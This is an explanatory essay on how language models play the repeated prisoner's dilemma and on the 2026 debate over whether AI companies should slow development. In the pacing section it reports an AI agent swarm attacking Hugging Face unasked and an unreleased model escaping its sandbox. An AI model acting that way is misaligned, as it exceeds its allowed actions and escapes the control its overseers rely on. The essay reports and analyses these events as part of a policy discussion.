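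Pal and colleagues chose settings that make the models nearly deterministic, so a model's 50 answers are not like answers from 50 people. A score of 50 mostly shows that the model gives the same answer to the same wording. The cooperative move, L, was also listed first, so a model that tended to pick the first option would have looked nice. But that can't be the main explanation, because most of the models switched to R when the researchers added certain sentences to the prompt.

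Pal and colleagues then checked which of the five strategies were partner strategies. In an endless match, all of them are. If the match has a 1 percent chance of ending after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's still qualify. Like win-stay, lose-shift, Claude's strategy fails because constant defection against it scores slightly more than cooperation. At δ = 0.99 the difference is only 301 points to 300, so the failure hardly matters in practice.

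The classification also depends on how much history the prompt contains. When the prompt described the last two rounds, Claude defected even after a round of mutual cooperation if the other agent alone had defected in the round before it. With this two-round history, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had partner strategies for a practically endless match, but Gemini and Llama did not.

In tournaments among the inferred strategies, Claude's came first in 12 of 15 versions of the experiment. Pal and colleagues see this as a success for Forgiver, but a narrow one. In the original version, the four models other than Gemini always cooperate with each other, so the ranking depends on how each of them does against Gemini, which sometimes opens with a defection. Unlike grim trigger, Forgiver can return to cooperation after that.

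### When cooperation should stop paying

If the models were choosing whatever maximizes their payoff, they should cooperate less when the game is likely to end sooner. Pal and colleagues told them that the game would end after each round with a probability of 1, 10, 20 or 50 percent. At 50 percent, δ is 1/2, and cooperating is only just worthwhile even when the other player uses grim trigger.

Gemini responded most clearly to the rising chance of stopping, opening with cooperation 49, 45, 30 and then 10 times out of 50. GPT-5 became less forgiving when the chance of stopping was 50 percent, but still opened with cooperation 49 times. Claude gave the same answers at every chance of stopping, although at δ = 1/2 a player who always defects against Forgiver can expect 7.3 points, compared with 6 for one who cooperates.

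Llama's result shows that a model can pass the equilibrium test without responding to how likely the game is to stop. Llama switched to something very close to grim trigger when the prompt mentioned any chance of stopping, even 1 percent, and kept playing that way at higher chances. Grim trigger is still an equilibrium at δ = 1/2, so Llama had a partner strategy at every value of δ.

Pal and colleagues also varied the payoffs. Each player received 10 for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating with a defector, 10 + x for defecting on a cooperator, and x for mutual defection. With these payoffs, the threshold for both tit for tat and grim trigger is δ ≥ x/10. At x = 10, mutual defection gives players as much as mutual cooperation, so cooperation isn't worthwhile however long the game is expected to last. The next table shows how many times out of 50 each model opened with cooperation.

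| x | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 46 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 9 | 50 | 5 | 48 | 48 | 50 |
| 10 | 50 | 14 | 50 | 8 | 50 |

GPT-5 cooperated far less as soon as the game stopped being a dilemma. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama still cooperated on the first move every time, although this could now only lose them points against tit for tat or grim trigger. It seems unlikely that these three models chose their first moves by calculating points.

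### One added sentence

The same models gave up cooperation easily when the prompt contained one more sentence. The counts are again cooperative openings out of 50.

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 41 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| "Play like a pro" | 50 | 42 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| "Think about winning" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 50 |
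| "Maximize your own number of points" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| An instruction to outscore the other agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| An instruction to exploit the other agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 |

When told to exploit the other agent, all five models switched to defection, except that GPT-5 and Llama sometimes cooperated in the first round. Defection also makes sense when the instruction is to outscore the other agent, because a player who cooperates first risks finishing behind.

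The instruction to maximize points had a surprising effect. It did not change the game, since the original prompt already said that the reward was the total number of points, but Claude and GPT-4o went from always opening with cooperation to never doing so, and Gemini stopped too. Against their own copies, the three models would now earn about 1 point a round instead of 3. Gemini and GPT-4o still cooperated about a quarter of the time after mutual cooperation, but with these openings they would rarely reach it. The three models' cooperation in the original experiment therefore did not come from a settled view about how to earn the most points.

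Four other sentences, such as "Think about fair outcomes", made all five models open with cooperation every time. "Be a saint" made four of the models cooperate unconditionally, but Llama still retaliated every time the other agent alone had defected.

### Exactly ten rounds

Pal and colleagues then had the models play each other, and copies of themselves, in all 15 possible pairings. When told that the interaction would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When told that it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of each of its games, and there were no other defections.

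GPT-5's defection in the last round was the best possible play against the other four models. They cooperated to the end whatever happened, so GPT-5 earned 32 points instead of 30. Defecting in a known last round requires no assumptions about the opponent, so it is surprising that none of the others did it.

Some newer models defect late in the game when the prompt states the number of rounds. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including ten games of cooperation. The prompts used random letters for the moves, listed them in random order, and stated the number of rounds. Gemini 3 Pro opened with cooperation 87 percent of the time and still cooperated more than half the time in round 9. Neither it nor Gemini 3.1 Pro ever cooperated in round 10.

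Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in the first round at least 99 percent of the time and in the final round about 57 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent of final rounds for people, typically. Affonso suggests that these models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but accepts that they may not apply backward induction to such choices. The 57 percent figure probably understates their willingness to cooperate in the final round, because they played against fixed strategies, some of which defect often, and Opus 4.6 cooperated only 4.5 percent of the time after an opponent's defection. Tit for tat would also be defecting against many of those opponents by round 10, so much of the decline may be retaliation rather than a response to the approaching end.

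### Whole matches and written reasons

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven evolutionary tournaments, in which the highest-scoring players multiplied between phases. Most of the tournaments included ten classic strategies. The language models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, all small models that their developers have since replaced. The models made 31,949 moves and had to write a short rationale for each one.

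The prompt gave the chance that the match would end after each round. The table shows how often the two more advanced models cooperated.

| Chance of ending | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

At δ = 0.25, defecting first pays even against grim trigger. Gemini acted accordingly. GPT-4o mini never defected first in that tournament and had died out by the third of five phases, and the final population consisted of 16 copies of Gemini and 8 of suspicious tit for tat. (Each tournament ran only once, so the exact numbers owe something to luck.)

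In the longer matches the two models looked much more alike. After a round of mutual cooperation, both cooperated again at least 98 percent of the time. They cooperated far less often after a partner had defected on them. In matches with a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, Gemini cooperated in the round after such a defection 3 percent of the time and GPT-4o mini 16 percent. In the last tournament, where most of the players were language models, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated after such a defection 63 percent of the time.

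OpenAI's larger GPT-4 was far less forgiving. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had it play ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again. The result held when they changed the labels, the order of the options and the cover story. Defecting also scored more than forgiving. With their payoffs, nine rounds of defecting against a cooperator earned 90 points, while cooperating would have earned 72. When the prompt mentioned that players sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 did return to cooperation, much as people become more lenient when they know mistakes are possible. The experiment also included Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models. All five models are now several generations old.

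Language models can also be too forgiving. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Fontana, Pierri and Aiello matched GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 with opponents that moved at random. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all three were at least as cooperative as a typical human player. But according to Pal and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 failed to retaliate even against opponents that cooperated less than 30 percent of the time. Llama 3 behaved more like grim trigger.

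In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered language models in a tournament with 240 classical strategies. They found that the models did about as well as the best of these strategies and were nice, provocable and generous. They called a model "nice" if it tended to cooperate in the first round, which is a weaker property than never defecting first.

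They also switched the opponent's strategy in the middle of a match and compared the models with ten people. These results are difficult to use because the paper is inconsistent. According to the abstract, the models adapted to the switch as well as people or better, but according to the list of contributions, they adapted less well. In the results table, the models recovered in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4. The table also lists an average payoff of 4.25 alongside a cooperation rate of 81 percent, but at the stated payoffs a player who cooperates that often can average at most 3.4 points a round.

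### Newer models, and the same model twice

In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models wrote complete strategies in words and then turned them into programs, rather than choosing moves themselves. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompt styles.

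The neutral strategies best indicate what a model does by default, and they were hard to tell apart from the cooperative ones. With the standard prompt, neutral programs written by GPT-5.4 Mini cooperated with each other in 88 percent of rounds, and those written by the other three models did so in nearly all rounds.

The programs then competed in simulated populations of twelve that began with four players of each type. Without noise, the cooperative type took over most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral type did in the other two. When Zúñiga Bolívar added noise by reversing 10 percent of moves, the aggressive type won more often than it had without noise in all twelve. In noisy populations that began with eight aggressive players, the aggressive type won 52 to 77 percent of the time, compared with the 67 percent expected by chance.

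One style of prompt had the models criticize and rewrite their own strategies. For all four models, this raised the scores of aggressive programs relative to cooperative ones, which Zúñiga Bolívar sees as a danger. But the aggressive programs improved partly by becoming less aggressive. Before the rewriting, Claude's aggressive programs averaged 1 point a round against each other, the score for constant mutual defection. Afterwards they averaged 2.4 points, which they could only have reached by cooperating a good deal.

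Affonso found much larger differences between models. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8 percent in Gemini 2.0 to 57 percent in Gemini 3. Among OpenAI's smaller models, it fell from 50 percent in GPT-4o mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 averaged 48 percent. These averages are not fully comparable because most of the larger models played only against fixed strategies, while the smaller ones also played each other. A model that reciprocates will cooperate less if more of its opponents defect.

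The results for Llama 3.3 70B are the hardest to reconcile. In the experiment by Pal and colleagues, it always opened with cooperation and always continued to cooperate after mutual cooperation. In Affonso's data, the same model cooperated 14 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 22 percent after its opponent had defected, which is the reverse of reciprocity. Affonso's prompts announced ten rounds and used changing labels, the settings allowed more randomness, and the averages include games other than the prisoner's dilemma. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, and if they do, whether Llama appears cooperative depends partly on how it is tested.

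*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) makes this criticism more generally. Its experiments with four models vary the format of the persona description, the framing of the instructions, and how the prompt presents earlier rounds. Experimenters usually make these choices once and don't revisit them.

### Do models recite?

If a model is repeating what it has read about tit for tat, its moves should follow the familiar wording even when that wording no longer fits the payoffs. Ong (2026) tested this in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* with two models that are now old, GPT-4o and the small open model Mistral-Nemo.

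In the standard version, each player served one year in prison if both cooperated and three if both defected. In the flipped version, Ong swapped the names of the moves, so each player served one year if both chose "defect", and a player who chose "cooperate" against "defect" went free while the other served five years. A nice player should therefore choose "defect" in the flipped game. Of the three wordings, one named the iterated prisoner's dilemma, one kept only the prison story and the words "cooperate" and "defect", and one used the letters X and Y and losses in dollars. The table shows how often each model opened with "defect", or with the letter that replaced it, in 20 runs per condition.

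| Wording | GPT-4o, standard | GPT-4o, flipped | Mistral-Nemo, standard | Mistral-Nemo, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named, with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Game named, without reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prison story, with reasoning | 0% | 35% | 10% | 15% |
| Prison story, without reasoning | 0% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Neutral letters, with reasoning | 5% | 100% | 11% | 75% |
| Neutral letters, without reasoning | 25% | 70% | 0% | 90% |

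When the prompt named the game, both models chose the word "cooperate" every time. In the flipped game, they therefore opened by trying to exploit the other player, even though they recommended tit for tat in their written reasoning because it starts by cooperating. This seems to reflect confusion rather than selfishness. Although "cooperate" is the dominant move in the flipped game, neither model ever chose the dominant move in the standard game, and the reasoning that Ong quotes doesn't mention dominance.

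In the prison version, asking GPT-4o to reason seems to have made it less likely to adapt to the flipped payoffs. It adapted in 14 of 20 runs without reasoning and in 7 of 20 with it. With so few runs the difference could be chance, but the reasoning text shows GPT-4o partly reverting to the famous payoffs, in which the defector goes free.

With neutral letters, both models mostly followed the payoffs and still usually opened by cooperating, so they don't need the familiar words to cooperate. But neutral letters may not disguise the game completely. In one run, GPT-4o called Y cooperation in its reasoning, although the prompt had not used the word. Pal and colleagues also used Axelrod's payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, which appear in many textbooks. Their second set, with 10 for mutual cooperation and x for mutual defection, is less recognizable, and most of the models opened just as cooperatively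 with it.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models reason. They point out that models presumably trained on the same books play quite differently, that no book describes how to play against another language model, and that the models' written rationales fit their moves. The first point is weaker than it looks, because companies also train their models differently after pretraining, and a difference in general tendencies would produce different styles of play without any reasoning.

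The paper's best evidence that a model's rationale influences its moves is an arithmetic error. In the tournament where matches had a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always defected. In its rationale for one of its rare cooperative moves, it miscalculated the expected length of the match as four rounds instead of 1.33 and concluded that cooperation was worth trying. If the rationale were only a justification added to a move that the model would have made anyway, the error should not have changed the move. In the same rationale, Gemini also recommended tit for tat, reciting its standard description as "nice", "retaliatory" and "forgiving".

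GPT-4o mini's rationales in that tournament were different. One included the 75 percent chance that the match would end, but this had no effect on the conclusion, which was to cooperate because doing so "could foster trust".

### Telling three explanations apart

The three explanations of nice play make different predictions when the game changes.

| Change | If the model calculates its points | If it repeats advice about tit for tat | If it is agreeable by disposition |
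|---|---|---|---|
| The future becomes too short for cooperation to pay | It defects first | It cooperates if it recognizes the game | It cooperates |
| The names of the moves are swapped | It follows the payoffs | It follows the names | It chooses what is good for both players |
| Unfamiliar wording hides the game | No change | It becomes less nice | No change |
| The partner changes every round | It cooperates less | It cooperates if it recognizes the game | No change |
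| The partner will cooperate whatever happens | It defects first | It cooperates | It cooperates |

No single explanation fits all the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to calculation when the game was likely to end sooner. GPT-5 also came close in its last-round defections and its response to x = 10, though the chance of stopping barely affected its opening moves. GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo recited when the prompt named the game. Claude Sonnet 4's indifference to both the stopping chance and the payoffs looks more like a disposition, but it abandoned cooperation when the prompt asked it to maximize its points, so an instruction can easily override any agreeable disposition it has.

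Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared how five small open models played with fixed and changing partners over 100 rounds, with "blue" and "yellow" as the moves. In the human data they used for comparison, people cooperated 56 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 29 percent when partners changed, as one would expect if they care about retaliation. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round in both conditions. Gemma's cooperation rate fell only from 93 to 88 percent, and Llama 3.1 and Phi-mini cooperated more with changing partners. Gao and Raffo conclude that several of the models tend strongly to cooperate by default.

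That may be right, but blue was always the cooperative move and always came first in the prompt. A model that answers "blue" a hundred times in a row may be disposed to cooperate or merely to say "blue", and swapping the colours would show which.

For larger models, the most informative comparison would be between a model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Both versions have been trained on the same texts about tit for tat. If the earlier version is just as nice under neutral wording, the texts it was trained on are probably enough to explain the niceness. If niceness appears only afterwards, the later training is the likelier cause. Affonso and Zúñiga Bolívar both suspect the later training, because models from different companies differ so much, but they compared finished models, which also differ in size and in the texts they were trained on. Experimenters could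 test whether a model's move depends on the calculation in its written reasoning by altering that reasoning before the model gives its move, for example by correcting Gemini's figure of four rounds, and checking whether the move changes too.

The clearest way to separate calculation from the other two explanations is to pair a model with a partner that never retaliates, and Akata and colleagues have tried something close to this. They told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and otherwise always cooperate. GPT-4 defected in every round, although it had cooperated in all ten rounds with its own copy. The same test on Claude Opus 4.6, the most cooperative model in Affonso's comparison, would show whether its niceness also depends on the prospect of retaliation.

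## AI companies deciding whether to slow down

When researchers test language models, they state the payoffs in the prompt and start the match with no history. AI companies considering a slowdown have no agreed payoffs, and they were racing one another long before their leaders proposed one. In the second half of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower development, and a public argument followed about whether a company should slow down before its competitors do. If slowing down counts as cooperating and racing ahead as defecting, the argument tests the advice never to defect first, though only some of the participants describe it as a game.

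### From August to November

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI systems had been helping to build their successors since about the summer, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps.

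1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, but the other two need partners. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised within a day to match the commitment on evaluators, and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Amodei also asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver, because competitors who discuss holding back their products may be breaking antitrust law, which exists to prevent cooperation that keeps prices high.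 Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman accepted that a shift towards safety would have a downside. He also said that OpenAI would not wait for Congress (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI slowed down first. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused training of its most advanced models after an unreleased one escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, dates the delay to September, which is still before any delay at Anthropic.

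On 30 November, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and bring the model's behaviour closer to human intentions, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. According to Lotz, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

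Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied the same day with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building smarter AI under two principles, which Downes (2026) quotes in a piece of the same title: "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence gets relative to people, and proof of sufficient safeguards before each new capability threshold. Downes, a commentator on educational technology, reads this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Altman and Brockman want the leading companies to adopt such limits together, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that they will find out how hard it is to get every leading developer to agree.

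None of this amounts to a pause in AI development, which Amodei (2026) calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The prisoner's dilemma has only two moves, cooperate and defect, and a company that delays one training run by six weeks is doing something between the two.

### The case against stopping alone

The writer Scott Alexander objects to a stronger demand, which he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). Under his definition, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, companies that take the dangers of AI seriously must stop even if they expect others to keep racing, and their employees should quit.

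Alexander's first choice is a pause that everyone joins, including governments. But he thinks this probably won't happen, and that much of the hope for a good outcome depends on a fallback called Plan C. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) summarizes Plan C as follows.

1. The companies that care most about safety race ahead and build up as large a lead as they can.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, these companies agree on a pause among themselves.
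3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
4. They release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

If the careful companies stop now, nobody will be in a position to carry out steps 2 to 4. That is the core of Alexander's case, and it has considerable force. The companies most likely to obey a moral demand to stop are the ones that Alexander would most like to see in front. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, makes a similar argument from economics: safety measures cost money and time, and only a company with a lead can afford them. (Mechanize, a company that was recruiting engineers, sponsored the post. Decker says the sponsorship did not affect his views.)

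*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply in which Alexander compares the demand to asking one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs, or to asking Ukraine to surrender because war is evil. He says that a failure to reach a bargain does not mean the better side should give in.

In repeated-game terms, Alexander is objecting to the strategy of always cooperating. His objection does not apply to tit for tat, which stops cooperating when the other player defects. Axelrod also made an exception to his own advice for the case where nobody reciprocates.

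### Replies to Alexander

Mowshowitz grants Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause may well fail and that people should prepare for this. He doubts that calls to stop do much harm to the fallback. He thinks extreme calls might, but he expects reasonable ones to help even Plan C, though he isn't sure. He also argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

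In a later essay, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers how a careful company affects its competitors. Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic's good practices attract staff and customers and other companies copy them. But Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence in order to lead the Race to the Top, induces others to race towards superintelligence too. Plan C has the same weakness. Its supporters treat the speed of the less careful companies as fixed, when it partly depends on how fast the careful ones go. Independent learners in the repeated game make the same mistake, which leads them into mutual defection.

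Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, appeals to the golden rule and to Kant to argue that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He thinks Plan C fails this test because any group that trusts itself more than its rivals could adopt it. He sees little practical difference between Plan C and the openly nationalist argument that America must get there first, since in both, the good side accelerates so that the bad side cannot win. He also suggests that in an average conflict, both sides have equally good grounds for thinking they are right.

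Alexander answers that he prefers bargains too, and that he accepts some risk that the careful companies will fail to agree on their pause. Finite games suggest this risk is large, because players tend to cooperate early and defect near the end. Under Plan C, the companies would instead compete for years and begin to cooperate when one of them could gain most by continuing alone.

Pace replies to Alexander's analogies with others, including one in which drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government of Mexico. A group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government should reward the citizens or arrest them as well. Unlike Ukraine, which did not endanger the world by defending itself, these citizens add to the danger. The better comparison depends on how dangerous the careful company's own AI would be, which an analogy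 cannot show.

### Who cooperates first?

The advice never to defect first is meant for players who have not yet defected, so it gives a company no reason to stop racing once everyone is racing. Tit for tat and grim trigger both follow this advice, and both would keep defecting in that position.

Finding out who started the race would not help much. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese companies could each point to a competitor that was already racing. Under Sugden's rules of standing, a company that thinks its competitors began the race can consider everything it does justified. The companies could therefore all follow the rule "never defect without provocation" and still not slow down.

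To get out of mutual defection, someone has to cooperate while the others are still defecting. Williams did this repeatedly in the 1950 match at RAND until Alchian followed, and Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift do it automatically. Two companies can't learn from these examples which of them should cooperate first, and each would rather the other did.

Amodei's Race to the Top is one answer. He says that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. If this works, it changes the payoffs by adding a bonus for cooperating. With the standard points, a bonus of more than 2 would make cooperation the better move even in a single round, so it would no longer matter who went first. Such a bonus is plausible for an easy measure like admitting evaluators, which OpenAI matched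 in a day. It is harder to believe that an advantage in recruiting could make up for a year without a new model.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a company pausing alone. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped capability research, either all its largest training runs or those and smaller experiments too. It defines the pause to suit its own teams and offers to work with other companies and countries on a better definition. It keeps its staff and moves them to safety research and products. If others do not pause in response, the company resumes training.

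Irving uses game theory explicitly. The comparison with tit for tat below goes beyond his summary, but it shows why the condition matters. Suppose two companies are stuck in mutual defection, with the usual payoffs and δ = 0.9, and one pauses for two rounds. A competitor that plays tit for tat will cooperate in the second round, and both can then keep cooperating. If the competitor is still racing in the second round, the first company goes back to racing in the third. The table shows the first company's expected total payoff from the start of the pause. In the last column, the payoff for pausing alone is much lower, because a company that falls behind loses customers, staff and investors.

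| | Cooperating alone earns 0 | Cooperating alone earns −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep racing | 10 | 10 |
| Pause, and the competitor follows | 27 | 7 |
| Pause, and the competitor races on | 8.1 | −29.9 |
| Stop for good while the competitor races on | 0 | −200 |

With the usual payoffs, a company loses 1.9 points if its pause fails and gains 17 if it succeeds, so the pause is worth trying if the chance that the competitor will follow is above about 10 percent. A company that stops for good loses 10 points if the competitor never follows, so Alexander's objection is much weaker against Irving's proposal. In the last column, however, the same pausing strategy loses points even if the competitor is certain to follow in the next round. Whether a conditional pause makes sense therefore depends heavily on how much ground a company loses before the competitor responds. Irving's version limits this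 loss by letting work on products continue.

Like tit for tat, a conditional pause offers cooperation and withdraws it if the other side does not reciprocate. But a company can offer a pause to a competitor that has just defected, which tit for tat would never do. Tit for tat also responds after one round, while a company planning a pause needs more patience and has to decide beforehand how many weeks or months it will wait.

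Irving also acknowledges that a conditional pause is not strictly easier for companies to agree to than an unconditional one, even though it commits them to less. He says a company must promise to act on ambiguous evidence about how others are responding, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

The events of 2026 support his view. OpenAI paused training in August after its own model had escaped. Anthropic delayed training in November, and Amodei presented the delay as a decision to hold the company to a higher standard. Neither company needed the other's example to do what it did, although the sequence looks like reciprocity. A company running a conditional pause would have to decide whether a delay like Anthropic's counted as following, and it would have a commercial interest in deciding that the delay did not count.

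### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

So far we have used the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, in which a company always does better by racing. This may not be true if racing could cause a disaster that also harms the company responsible. Suppose the risk of disaster lowers both companies' payoffs, and lowers them more if both race than if only one does. Subtracting these losses from the usual points can produce four different games.

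| Loss to each side if one races | Loss to each side if both race | T | R | P | S | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 | −0.5 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | −2 | −1 | Chicken |
| 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | −2 | −2.5 | Stag hunt |
| 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 | −3 | −2.5 | Pausing is always better |

In chicken, mutual racing is the worst outcome for both sides, so each wants to race if the other will give way and to give way if the other will race. A side gains by convincing the other that it will never stop. The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. In this game, each side prefers to pause if the other does, and races only for fear that the other will race. With the numbers in the third row, pausing is better if the other side is more likely than not to pause too.

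In the prisoner's dilemma, the advice never to defect first needs to be backed by the threat of retaliation, because defecting is tempting. In the stag hunt, players aren't tempted to defect, but they need confidence in each other. Outside evaluators could provide much of that confidence without any punishment. In the last row, a company should pause whatever its competitors do, so it wouldn't need the advice.

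Much of the 2026 debate is about which row describes the world, though few participants put it that way. Decker sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years, which puts him near the first row. Others think superintelligence built under present conditions would very probably kill everyone. They are close to the last row, and for them SURA is no sacrifice. David Manheim, whose proposal is discussed below, calls the present race a "game of chicken".

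Alexander thinks the risk depends on who is racing. Suppose racing actually lowers everyone's score by 4 points, whether either company races or both do. The payoffs are then T = 1, R = 3, P = −3 and S = −4, which is a stag hunt. Now suppose each company believes that its own racing would lower scores by only 1 point, because it is careful, while its competitor's would lower them by 4. Each now expects 4 points from racing alone instead of 1. T is above R again, so each company sees a prisoner's dilemma, even though the actual payoffs are the same. This example puts numbers on Buterin's moral objection, which he does not state as a game. Alexander could still be right, because one company may really be safer than another. But a company's confidence in its own care is poor evidence of that when its competitors are just as confident.

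### Several companies, and moves that nobody sees

Each match in Axelrod's tournaments had two players, so a strategy could cooperate with one opponent and defect against the next. Anthropic cannot cooperate with OpenAI by pausing while it races against xAI, because the same training run affects both. If it ends a pause because one competitor kept racing, it also punishes the competitors that paused.

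This weakens one of the more hopeful results about niceness. At δ = 0.9, tit-for-tat players do as well as the defectors around them if they play just under 5 percent of their matches with one another, because they lose so little in their matches with defectors. A few companies that pause together don't have this protection against companies that keep racing. The trailing companies catch up, as Decker warns, so the pause can last no longer than the pausing companies' lead.

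The condition on a conditional pause is also harder to meet when there are more players. If a company has five competitors and each independently has an 80 percent chance of pausing too, all five will do so only about a third of the time. The company could require only three or four to pause, but it would have to announce this in advance, and each competitor could then hope to be among those that keep racing.

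The companies also cannot see one another's moves directly, only released models, which may appear months after training. Anthropic's pause on general release, for example, looks the same from outside whether the company has stopped training or is training faster than ever. As in games where players misread moves, two companies could each believe that the other broke a pause first.

This is the main reason Amodei's first step, embedded evaluators, is useful. He calls them the key to verifying any commitment on pace, and Constantin reports that Anthropic's will have desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Evaluators would also shorten the time between a defection and the response. *A Continuous Dilemma* reports experiments in which people cooperated much more when they could react quickly. A company that discovers a rival's secret training run within days loses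 much less than one that finds out when the model is released.

### A prize that ends the game

Retaliation deters defection only if the later loss outweighs the immediate gain. With the usual payoffs, grim trigger deters a first defection when δ is at least 0.5. But the first company to build superintelligence might gain far more than those payoffs assume. If T rises from 5 to 50, for example, and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold becomes (50−3)/(50−1), or about 0.96. The defector now gains 47 points at once and still loses 2 in every later round, so the game must continue for 23.5 more rounds on average, instead of one, for the punishment to cancel the gain.

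Tit for tat fails completely at this temptation. Its threshold would be 47/3, and δ cannot be greater than 1. A player could alternate between defecting and cooperating, and would average about 25 points a round in a long match. In fact tit for tat can deter a first defection only if T is at most 6. So a conditional pause that forgave as readily as tit for tat would not hold back a company that expected a very large prize, however long the future. (With T at 50, two players would also do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. Companies could hardly take turns at winning a race that only one can win.)

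Winning the prize may also end the game. Suppose a company that races while the others pause gets 50 points and no further rounds follow. Mutual cooperation is worth 3/(1−δ), so pausing is better only if δ is at least 0.94. This threshold is slightly lower than the 0.96 required when the game continues, because the defector no longer collects 1 point a round afterwards. But the losers never get another move, so they can't retaliate, and grim trigger deters no better than always cooperate. A company's only reason to pause is the value of continued cooperation, which at δ = 0.9 is 30 points, less than the prize of 50.

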